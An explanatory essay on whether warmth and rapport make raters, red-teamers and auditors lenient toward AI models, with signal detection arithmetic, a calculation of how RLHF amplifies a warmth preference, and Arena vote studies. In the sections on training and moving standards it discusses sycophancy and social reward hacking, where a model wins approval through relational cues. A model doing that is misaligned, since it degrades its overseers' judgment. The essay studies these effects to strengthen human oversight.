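# Rapport and liking as a source of bias in people who oversee AI models

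## Who checks AI models, and what leniency means

Companies that build AI models rely on people to judge those models. Some of these people score a model's answers during training, some try to make it misbehave before release, and some check whether the model and its developer meet a standard. An *overseer* is anyone whose judgment affects a model's training, release or use. Many chatbots write in a friendly, encouraging manner, and some users grow attached to them. Overseers encounter the same manner, which could make them more lenient. A fault that an overseer lets pass can reach everyone who uses the model.

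Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 3 May because a refund window is about to close. The right answer is 61. One model replies with only "60". Another says this is a smart thing to check, gives the same 60, and wishes the user luck with the refund. A rater then scores both answers for accuracy from one to five. Both contain the same error, so they should get the same score. If the curt answer gets a 1 and the friendly one a 3, something other than accuracy has influenced the rater.

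### Raters, red-teamers and auditors

A *rater* scores model answers or picks the better of two. For *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), the Guardian spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI output for Google. One described the job as reading a prompt and two sample responses, choosing the response that fits the guidelines better, and marking any violations. She knew almost nothing about where the responses were going or what they were for. One rater's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and another had to finish each task within 10 minutes.

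Research projects that collect ratings show a similar range. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people took a median of 82.3 seconds per example to assess feedback on short pieces of fiction. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a deliberately hard query took about 419 seconds. Annotators for *JudgmentBench* (2026) had instructions to stop at 20 minutes even if they wanted longer. A rater therefore spends between a minute and half an hour with any one answer, which is often labeled only "A" or "B".

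A single rating has very little effect. Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many aggregated data points and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Other developers do train on raters' choices, through a reward model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Either way, the risk comes from biases that thousands of raters share, because one rater's quirks are averaged out.

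A *red-teamer* tries to find a model's faults by making it misbehave. The nearest older trade is penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a company's computer systems with its permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, describes penetration testers as people who search creatively for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together. Red-teaming a chatbot is much like this, but the attack is usually a conversation. The red-teamer chooses what to ask, reads the reply, changes the approach and tries again, and usually knows which model they are testing.

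Few published figures show how long individual red-teamers spend with a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. A developer's own staff can presumably spend longer. A red-teamer may well talk to the same model every working day for weeks, unlike people who rate anonymous answers.

The product of all this is a list of faults, which the developer can fix before release. A short list is hard to read, though. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour that an evaluation turns up is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A red-teamer who eased off leaves the same short list as one who pushed hard against a safe model. (The roles also blur at the edges: the GlobalLogic worker who compared pairs of answers was occasionally asked to stump the model.)

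An *auditor* judges whether a model or its developer meets a standard and reports the verdict. Much of the work is reading and interviewing. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version and other materials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a one-month assessment window. Audits may become much longer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest typically takes a few weeks, and the third would tie a lead auditor to one company for several years.

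Auditors' verdicts are also gaining legal weight. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, and California followed in September with a public registry of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that check AI models against state law.

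An auditor can spend more hours with the developer's employees than with the model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 such companies, objected. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks find criticism difficult "because the staffers become almost your friends". His concern is that auditors will like the people who made the model, which can happen without their liking the model itself.

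### Warmth, rapport, attachment and halo

*Warmth* is friendliness and apparent good intent in a model's manner. Social psychologists treat it as separate from competence, which is how capable someone seems, and the distinction also applies to chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed one underlying model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, the same three levels of competence, which gave nine combinations. Similarly, only one of the two refund answers is warm, but they are equally competent on the point that counts because both contain the same mistake.

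*Rapport* is a sense of mutual ease and connection that builds up during an interaction. It can develop in a red-teamer, who interacts with the model at length, but not in a rater who only reads a finished answer, though the rater may notice warmth in it. A person can have this sense even if the ease isn't mutual. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of why people see human qualities in machines, cites Maeda and Stark's term "illusory rapport" for a user's feeling that a chatbot knows or remembers them.

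*Parasocial attachment* goes further. It is a one-sided emotional bond with a figure that does not return it in the ordinary way. Horton and Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction to describe how audiences related to radio and television personalities. The idea fits chatbots less neatly because they can talk back, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users who grow attached. It divides user behavior into anthropomorphism (crediting the model with a mind or a lasting identity), attachment proper (using affectionate language and seeking affection in return) and dependency (handing over decisions, or using the model in place of other people). Longitudinal studies cited in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that such bonds deepen as users disclose more and feel that the replies are responsive.

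An overseer's likelihood of forming a rapport with a model probably depends on how they interact with it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) lists what people commonly need to perceive in a close relationship: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither could be replaced without changing the relationship, and past exchanges shape later ones. Someone comparing a pair of anonymous answers has none of these. Someone who red-teams a model for weeks has at least some continuity, and more if the model keeps a memory between sessions. Kirk and colleagues consider it largely irrelevant whether the model "feels" anything, because the relationship gets its force from the user's perception.

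The *halo effect* is the spread of one good impression to unrelated qualities. For example, a rater might believe the arithmetic in the friendly refund answer because the answer is pleasant. A judge can also be lenient without a halo effect, by noticing the mistake and choosing to overlook it.

### Why people respond socially to machines

The standard explanation for why a trained professional would respond to software in this way comes from 1990s research by Clifford Nass and colleagues, known as "computers are social actors". They found mainly that people apply social habits to computers without believing that the computers are people. Users in those studies preferred machines that matched their own personality and machines that flattered them. Kirk and colleagues derive two conditions from this research. The technology must give social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and it must seem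 to be a source of communication itself, unlike a telephone, which carries someone else's. Chatbots easily meet both conditions, and so did ELIZA, a far simpler chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist using basic preprogrammed rules. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary had watched him build it for months and surely knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Knowing how a program works therefore seems to be weak protection against responding to it socially. One evolutionary account in Freire and colleagues' review holds that people over-detect minds because mistaking a rustling bush for a predator is far less dangerous than the opposite error. Most of the experiments cover single sessions, as Kirk and colleagues caution, so they are a better guide to a rater's first impression than to a red-teamer's response after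 weeks of working with a model.

### Leniency as a comparison

A social response is not yet a biased verdict. *Leniency* is a more favourable verdict than the same evidence would get if the judge did not like the one being judged. If V(e, liked) stands for the verdict on evidence e from a judge who likes the model, and V(e, not liked) for the verdict on the same evidence from the same judge without the liking, then

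leniency = V(e, liked) − V(e, not liked)

and a positive number means that liking has softened the verdict. For a red-teamer or an auditor, e also has to include evidence that the judge would have gathered had they felt no liking. Otherwise someone who stopped looking early would count as perfectly fair.

Nobody can observe both terms for one person on one occasion, so researchers approximate them, usually by showing similar people the same content in different tones. But people are inconsistent even when nothing changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Evidence of leniency therefore has to come from a lean across many judgments, not a single generous score. The choice of baseline also affects the result. If a rater marks the curt refund answer down for rudeness,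 part of the gap between the two scores is a penalty for coldness rather than a reward for warmth, so a plain, neutral version of the answer would be a better comparison.

Justified trust is one of several things that look like leniency but are not. If a model has been right on the last two hundred date questions, a rater may reasonably check the next one less closely, because the track record is evidence and belongs in e. A rough test of whether the rater's trust was earned is to keep the model's record the same, remove its friendly tone, and see whether the trust remains.

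Preferring friendly answers can also be legitimate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer to receive, and someone who prefers the kinder one has answered truthfully. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers on qualities that included tone and style, and were explicitly told that correctness was not the criterion. Warmth is part of the product in that setting. It leads to leniency when it changes a verdict on something else, such as whether 60 is the right number of days. Overall preference scores combine warmth with other qualities, so a vote for the friendlier answer does not show whether the voter noticed the mistake.

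*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear. It concerns what a model says, while warmth concerns how it says it. If the user had written "I make it 60, is that right?", a bare "yes" would have been sycophantic but not warm. A friendly "so close, it's actually 61!" would have been warm and honest. Singh and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy from encouraging attachment, since a model can agree with a false mathematical claim without emotional bonding, or push for a bond without agreeing to anything false. Sycophancy and warmth are harder to separate in practice because flattery involves both what a model says and how it says it. If a study changes both at once, its results don't show which change influenced the judge.

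*Automation bias* means deferring to a machine because it is a machine. A related idea is "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgment. Freire and colleagues note that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause it. A rater who assumes that computers can count days will pass the curt refund answer as readily as the friendly one. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance* whatever the cause, but only a difference between the two scores suggests that liking played a part.

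Another possible explanation for auditors' leniency has nothing to do with liking. Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can push them to soften critical conclusions. Even an auditor who dislikes the developer's staff may write a gentle report in order to be given access again, and a remedy aimed at liking would not address that motive.

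### What would settle the question for each role

Researchers can study fairly directly whether a warm manner leads raters to give higher scores on qualities unrelated to manner. Rating produces large records of votes, and an experimenter can make an answer's tone friendlier without changing its facts. Many participants in such experiments are ordinary users or paid members of the public, who resemble working raters reasonably well.

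Among red-teamers, the bias may develop more slowly and be harder to notice. Weeks of rapport with a model might lead a tester to probe less, stop sooner, or describe a fault as milder than it is. There is little direct evidence on this, and most of it comes from testers' own accounts, including that of one who came to believe a model was sentient. The rest has to come from related research, such as studies of people who interview other people.

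An auditor may come to like the model, its makers or both, and this could soften the auditor's formal verdict. AI auditing is too new to have a record long enough to measure this effect. Financial auditing and factory inspection have longer records, but those cover judgments of firms and people. Applying them to AI assumes that familiarity with a model or its makers affects auditors in much the same way as familiarity with a client.

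## How liking could change a judgment

To report a fault, an overseer has to look for it, recognise it, consider it serious enough to mention, and mention it. Liking could interfere at any of these points. A *halo* would make faults look smaller, and *reduced checking* would leave them unfound. *Reluctance to hurt* would lead the overseer to leave out a fault they had seen, while *identification* would lead them to speak for the model. A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. For instance, a second reader of the same transcript could correct a halo, but couldn't learn how the model would have answered questions the overseer didn't ask.

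### Four routes to leniency

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor, who acted warm and enthusiastic for half of them and cold and distrustful for the rest. The students who saw the warm version liked him far more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them found his looks appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found the same looks irritating. Another 34 students watched without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in the two versions, so the difference came from what he said. Most students denied that liking had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed that his looks and accent had made them dislike him, but their dislike had probably lowered their ratings of his looks and accent.

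Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo, in which people fill gaps in what they know with their general impression, from a strong one, in which that impression changes how they judge things they can observe directly. A rater who doesn't count the days between March and May and assumes that the friendly refund answer is right shows the weak kind. A rater who knows the answer is 61 but considers the friendly "60" a near miss shows the strong kind. The experiment measured appeal, which is a matter of taste, so it is a better guide to scores for helpfulness or seriousness than to scores for arithmetic.

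If there is a halo effect, severity scores should fall most where the grading leaves room for opinion. The effect shouldn't need long acquaintance, so raters are as exposed to it as anyone. Asking them whether they were biased won't reveal it. The effect may also be larger for bad work. Nisbett and Wilson cite an earlier experiment in which male students gave an essay higher marks if they believed an attractive woman had written it, and the boost was larger when the essay was poor.

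If liking a model makes an overseer check it less, they should spend less time, ask fewer follow-up questions and recalculate less before any score changes. They should miss faults that take effort to find, but rate the faults they do find as severely as usual. So far there is little support for this effect, at least among ordinary users. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), warmth did not predict how much people checked a chatbot's answers, though they agreed more with the warm version when it was wrong. A red-teamer has more scope to ease off than someone checking a single answer, because nobody sets the number of attacks in advance.

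Reluctance to hurt someone can make people's judgments kinder. An interviewer who asks about their own performance gets kinder answers than a third party who asks the same question (Nass et al., 1999, *Are people polite to computers?*). In the original test of whether this extends to machines, published in 1994, a computer taught students 20 facts, quizzed them and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the session, either on that computer or on an identical one in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with about ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and the ratings averaged 5.7 in both rooms.

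That result weakens one of the best-known pieces of evidence for the "computers are social actors" account. Heyselaar suspects that people are polite to a technology only while it is new. But the replication used a plain desktop computer that never referred to itself as "I", so it is weak evidence about how people treat a chatbot that thanks them and apologises for its mistakes. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been equally polite in both rooms. If overseers do soften their criticism to spare a model's feelings, their private notes should be harsher than their reports, and the gap should shrink when someone else delivers the verdict. An auditor who softens criticism is more likely to be sparing the feelings of the developer's staff.

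Identification would take the longest to develop. An overseer who has worked with one model for months may start to treat its reputation as partly their own and explain away faults that colleagues have found. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who are attached to an AI system may feel indebted to it or want to please it, though they discuss users in general rather than overseers. A red-teamer might object, perhaps rightly, that a colleague's prompt was unfair. The objection would suggest identification if the red-teamer made it for a familiar model but not for a rival that failed in the same way. The preference should also persist when the model's tone changes, because it attaches to a particular model rather than to a friendly manner. Raters who see only anonymous answers have little chance to develop identification.

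### Thresholds and discrimination

Some of these routes change how well an overseer tells good answers from bad, while others change only how much evidence the overseer needs before objecting. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each answer gives the overseer some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the overseer flags the answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Because the evidence is noisy, some sound answers look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine.

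Suppose that the evidence of a fault is normally distributed for both sound and faulty answers, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for sound answers and 1.5 for faulty ones. A judge whose threshold for flagging an answer is 0.75, halfway between the means, misses 22.7% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 22.7% of the sound ones. Now suppose that liking raises the threshold to 1.05. The judge can still tell faulty answers from sound ones as well as before, but now misses 32.6% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 14.7% of the sound ones.

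*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for recovering both quantities from a judge's record. If H is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, F is the share of sound answers that the judge flags, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

discrimination: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

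A c of zero means the threshold is halfway between the two means, and a positive c means the judge leans towards passing answers. The table compares the neutral and lenient judges with two who check less. The first reads every answer but takes in less of the evidence, which brings the two means closer together (0.9 apart, with the threshold still halfway). The second passes 13% of answers without reading them and treats the rest as the neutral judge would.

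| Judge | Faults missed | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.7% | 22.7% | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Lenient: threshold moves to 1.05 | 32.6% | 14.7% | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Reads everything less carefully | 32.6% | 32.6% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Passes 13% unread | 32.6% | 19.7% | 1.30 | 0.20 |

All three of the weaker judges miss the same share of faults, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart using only faulty answers. The test also needs sound answers, to show whether false flags fall or rise. Even then, a judge who skips answers looks partly lenient and partly undiscerning. Records of time spent, pages opened and questions asked would help to identify this judge.

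Overall accuracy is a poor guide as well. If half the answers are faulty, the neutral judge is right 77.3% of the time and the lenient one 76.3%, even though the lenient judge misses nearly 50% more faults. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions for often reporting accuracy and agreement with the AI but not the threshold. A study would need about 310 faulty answers in each tone to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change in misses, so small studies that find no effect of warmth are weak evidence that there isn't one.

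A higher threshold can be correct, because the best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does. If both errors are equally harmful, 0.75 is best when half the answers are faulty, and 1.05 is best when about 61% of them are sound. Moving to 1.05 is therefore leniency only if the overseer does it because of the model's charm rather than its record. A red-teamer should probably set the threshold low, since a false alarm takes a developer some hours to investigate, while a missed fault may reach the public.

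These measures also can't separate a halo from reluctance to hurt. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using a visual illusion in which arrow tails make a line look longer or shorter. They simulated observers who perceived the lines as 13% longer or shorter and whose threshold never moved. The illusion changed only c, and d′ stayed the same. Likewise, a judge whose halo subtracts 0.3 from the apparent evidence of a fault in every answer would produce the same 32.6% and 14.7% as a judge who perceives the evidence accurately but raises the threshold by 0.3.

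To tell these two judges apart, a researcher has to record what each one notices before they give a verdict. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring a system, which includes detecting problems, from intervening. Raters could first highlight anything that looks wrong and privately grade how serious it is, then score the answer. A judge influenced by a halo effect would already grade the problems as mild in private, whereas a reluctant judge would grade them harshly in private and then score the answer kindly.

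The model fits raters best, because an experimenter can give them a fixed set of answers and knows which are faulty. Red-teamers produce their own evidence, so a fair test would require planting known faults in an AI model and counting how many each red-teamer finds. Planting defects in a developer's safety documents might work for auditors, but it would be much more expensive.

### How training can enlarge a small bias

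A modest lean among raters can matter more than its size suggests if a developer trains on their choices. Suppose that raters compare pairs of answers that are equally good except that one is warmer, and that they choose the warm one 55% of the time. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A 55% win rate then implies

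reward gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

The developer next trains the chatbot to produce answers that earn high rewards, minus a KL penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the ideal result of this training. The answers' original probabilities are each multiplied by exp(reward ÷ penalty weight), then rescaled to add up to one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of a warm answer grow by a factor of exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. If 20% of the chatbot's answers were warm before training, the odds rise from 1:4 to 7.4:4, so about 65% are warm afterwards.

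The result is sensitive to the penalty. Doubling it to 0.2 brings the final share down to about 41%, and a penalty of 1 leaves it at 23%. The calculation also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' votes perfectly, that the preference for warmth is the same for every question, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that warm answers have no other advantage or disadvantage. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the 65% figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast for any actual chatbot.

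Collecting more votes wouldn't remove the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to raters whose preferences change under stress. If a share f of the votes shifts by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many votes there are. The 55% could therefore come from every rater slightly preferring warmth, or from a quarter of them preferring it 70% of the time while the rest are indifferent. Shared working conditions can also make the bias harder to measure. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with mildly correlated judgments provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that the size of such biases in real training data has not been measured.

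Some evidence supports the later steps in this chain, although it concerns sycophancy rather than warmth. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a mistake, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

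Reward models can also add errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons designed to isolate superficial features such as length, and traced the models' biases toward these features to the training data. A reward model might also treat warmth as a sign of quality more often than the raters did, in which case the 0.20 gap would be an underestimate.

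### When the standard moves

The calculation so far assumes that the raters' taste stays at 55%. Kirk and colleagues question this kind of assumption in arguing for *socioaffective alignment*, which means aligning an AI system while allowing for the influence that it and its user have on each other. In the usual approach to alignment, people specify what they want and then judge whether the system provides it, which treats their preferences as settled beforehand. Kirk and colleagues argue that in a sustained relationship, the system can affect both what a person wants and how that person perceives its behaviour. A system trained on human approval can therefore shape the preferences by which people judge it.

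One form of this has been called *social reward hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system uses relational cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. If friendliness earns high ratings, training will favour friendliness, even if nobody at the company wanted to influence the people giving the ratings.

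If a second round of training starts from the chatbot whose answers are now 65% warm, the same votes and the same penalty raise that share to about 93%. The effect compounds even if nobody's taste changes. Based on Kirk and colleagues' argument, people who have spent months with a warm chatbot might also come to expect warmth, which could raise the warm answers' share of votes from 55% to 60% and double the reward gap to 0.41. A developer comparing the two rounds would see approval rise and could mistake that for an improvement in the model.

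This argument is about what could happen, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that there has been little empirical study of how contact with AI changes people's preferences. It applies most directly to ordinary users whose ratings go into training, because they can talk to the same assistant every day. A contractor comparing anonymous answers has no such relationship, though they may well use a chatbot at home. A red-teamer's or auditor's sense of what counts as a fault could also shift, and they may stop recording a model's flattery once they are used to it.

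### Liking as evidence of quality

Liking is not always a source of bias, because people may like a model for being good. A considerate answer may also address the question more closely, and a red-teamer may grow fond of a model because it has behaved well under weeks of attack. Research on human interviewers offers some support for this, since early impressions of a candidate can predict competence. Even the raters' preference for agreeable answers seems partly justified, since in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) the largest margins in favour of validating answers often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

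*A meta-analysis of the relationship between rater liking and performance ratings* (Sutton, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) pooled research on how raters' liking for employees relates to the performance ratings they give. A correlation between the two can't show whether liking changes the ratings, because supervisors may like employees who do good work. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about halo research in general, which is why they used one instructor in two moods.

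The equivalent for AI is to change an answer's tone while keeping its facts the same. An experiment like this can reveal a bias, but it can't show whether liking is useful in ordinary oversight, where tone and quality may go together. To test that, researchers could have one group of overseers judge models as they normally appear and another judge the same material with the warmth edited out. They could then compare both groups' judgments with faults discovered later. The second group should predict those faults less well if liking carries real information, and better if it is mostly bias.

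Whether warmth is a useful clue to accuracy could also change over time. Suppose warm answers are correct 80% of the time and curt ones 70%. A hurried rater who can't check would be right to trust the warm answer a little more. But once a developer trains a chatbot on those ratings, the chatbot can earn the reward by being warm without being any more accurate, and warmth stops being a useful clue. Warmth may even come to indicate lower accuracy, since experiments have found higher error rates in models trained to be warmer.

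## What rater votes and annotation studies show

The training example in the previous section assumed that raters choose the warmer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Public records of real votes help show whether that figure is realistic. The votes come from volunteers, crowdworkers and paid annotators, so they offer no direct evidence about red-teamers or auditors.

### How Arena collects votes and adjusts for style

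Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and can pick the better answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, to keep it unbiased (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*), but each model's manner is visible throughout. Arena had collected just over two million votes by October 2024. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that voting is optional, so the record reflects people's decisions both to use the site and to vote.

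Individual judgments of this kind are very noisy. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how the education system could improve. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time but hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest of 20 scores was 0.27, and five were below zero.

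Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model from the training example. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference between the two answers on one feature of style, and γ measures how closely votes follow that feature. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore gives a z of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

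When Li and colleagues adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the features they included. If two models were equally accurate but one won more votes because it wrote longer answers, the original ranking would place that model higher, while the adjusted ranking would attribute the extra votes to length and place the two level.

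### Cheerful answers in the Arena votes

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added tone and emojis to this regression. A Gemini model labeled the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale. "Neutral" meant calm and factual, "positive" meant friendly, supportive and pleasant, and "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging. The top two labels are close to warmth, but they also cover excitement, which a model can show without seeming to care about the user.

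Positive answers beat neutral ones in 59% of pairings, and very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64%. Very positive answers beat positive ones in only 55%. Neutral answers did badly against every tone except mildly negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens when users ask the chatbot to mock them, so the rude answer is the one that follows instructions.

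These win rates take no account of which model wrote an answer or how long it was. The regression does, and it gives tone a small role:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |

The coefficient for length is about eight times the coefficient for very positive tone, which is about the same as the one for headers. If two models are evenly matched, one unit of length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, and one unit of very positive tone raises it to 50.7%. These units are normalised, so a unit of tone may be less than the full step from neutral to very positive, and that step could raise the chance of winning by more than 0.7 percentage points.

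When Chen and colleagues also ran the regression without length and formatting, the coefficient for very positive tone was 0.0419. Including those features reduces it by about a third, so some of the apparent appeal of cheerful answers probably comes from their being longer or better laid out. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a French study of about 137,000 votes, found similar overlaps among formatting, length and language. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links to votes.

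Adjusting for tone as well as style changed the ranking noticeably. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. This doesn't prove that voters had overrated the cheerful models because of their tone, since the β terms adjust for each model's average quality but not for how well it answered a particular question. A model may sound cheerful when it has just fixed a user's code and subdued when it can't find the bug, so voters who seem to prefer the cheerful tone may be rewarding the fix.

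Refusals could have a similar effect. A model that declines a request may sound dismissive and get a "negative" label, but lose the vote because it didn't help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated in ways the regression misses. Only an experiment that varies tone alone could settle this. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of style features such as length.

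### Which traits voters reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tested 40 traits of chatbot answers on three sets of human votes. In the 2026 version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and picks the one that shows more of a given trait, such as friendliness, or reports that the trait doesn't apply. The researchers then compare its picks with the human votes. Their measure, *strength*, is the product of two numbers:

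strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much the picks and the votes agree beyond chance. Because chance agreement here is 50%, κ is twice the agreement rate minus one. In the MultiPref data, for example, the answers differed in friendliness in 30% of pairs, and people chose the friendlier one in 71% of those, so κ is 0.42 and strength is about 0.12. A strength of zero can therefore mean that voters were indifferent to a trait or that the answers rarely differed in it.

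The Arena data in this study are 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref has 10,000 conversations, each with votes from two experts and two non-experts. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial or value-laden topics. The table gives the strength of each trait and, in brackets, how often people chose the answer with more of that trait when the two answers differed in it. The percentages are calculated from the published κ values.

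| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| More verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| More factually correct | 0.11 (68%) | 0.07 (76%) | 0.13 (76%) |
| More confident | 0.10 (62%) | 0.06 (65%) | 0.10 (61%) |
| Friendlier | 0.02 (53%) | 0.12 (71%) | 0.09 (62%) |
| More polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) |
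| More emojis | 0.00 (54%) | 0.00 (55%) | 0.00 (39%) |

Arena voters rewarded formatting and length most. Friendliness hardly affected their votes, and the effect of politeness was indistinguishable from zero. In the other two datasets, friendliness and politeness were both among the ten traits that voters rewarded most. The difference may come from the questions, since courtesy could matter more in a conversation about religion than in one about spreadsheets. It may also come from the voters, because Arena's are anonymous visitors who asked for whatever they wanted.

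Length has a high strength partly because one answer is longer in about 95% of pairs. In PRISM, when two answers differed in friendliness, the friendlier one won about as often as the longer one did when they differed in length, and in MultiPref it won slightly more often. Answers differed in emoji use in only 1–2% of pairs, so a strength of zero for emojis is weak evidence about whether people like them.

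In the Arena data, an answer that refused more than its rival won only about one time in eight. If many refusals were labeled negative in tone, part of the penalty for negative tone was a penalty for not answering.

The friendlier answer wins much less often here (53%) than answers with a very positive tone did in the sentiment analysis (64%). The sentiment figure compares two distinct steps on the tone scale, while the friendlier of two answers may be only slightly friendlier. The ranking in the sentiment analysis also included more expressive models released after the summer of 2024.

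Experts and non-experts in MultiPref liked the same traits, but the experts' votes followed them less closely. For verbosity, strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert votes and 0.37 in both non-expert sets. GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged the pairs, reached 0.38. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb. They published this comparison for the five traits on which the judges differed most. Friendliness isn't one of them, so experts and non-experts can't have differed on it by more than about 0.06. In this dataset, at least, expertise seems to do little to reduce people's preference for friendly answers.

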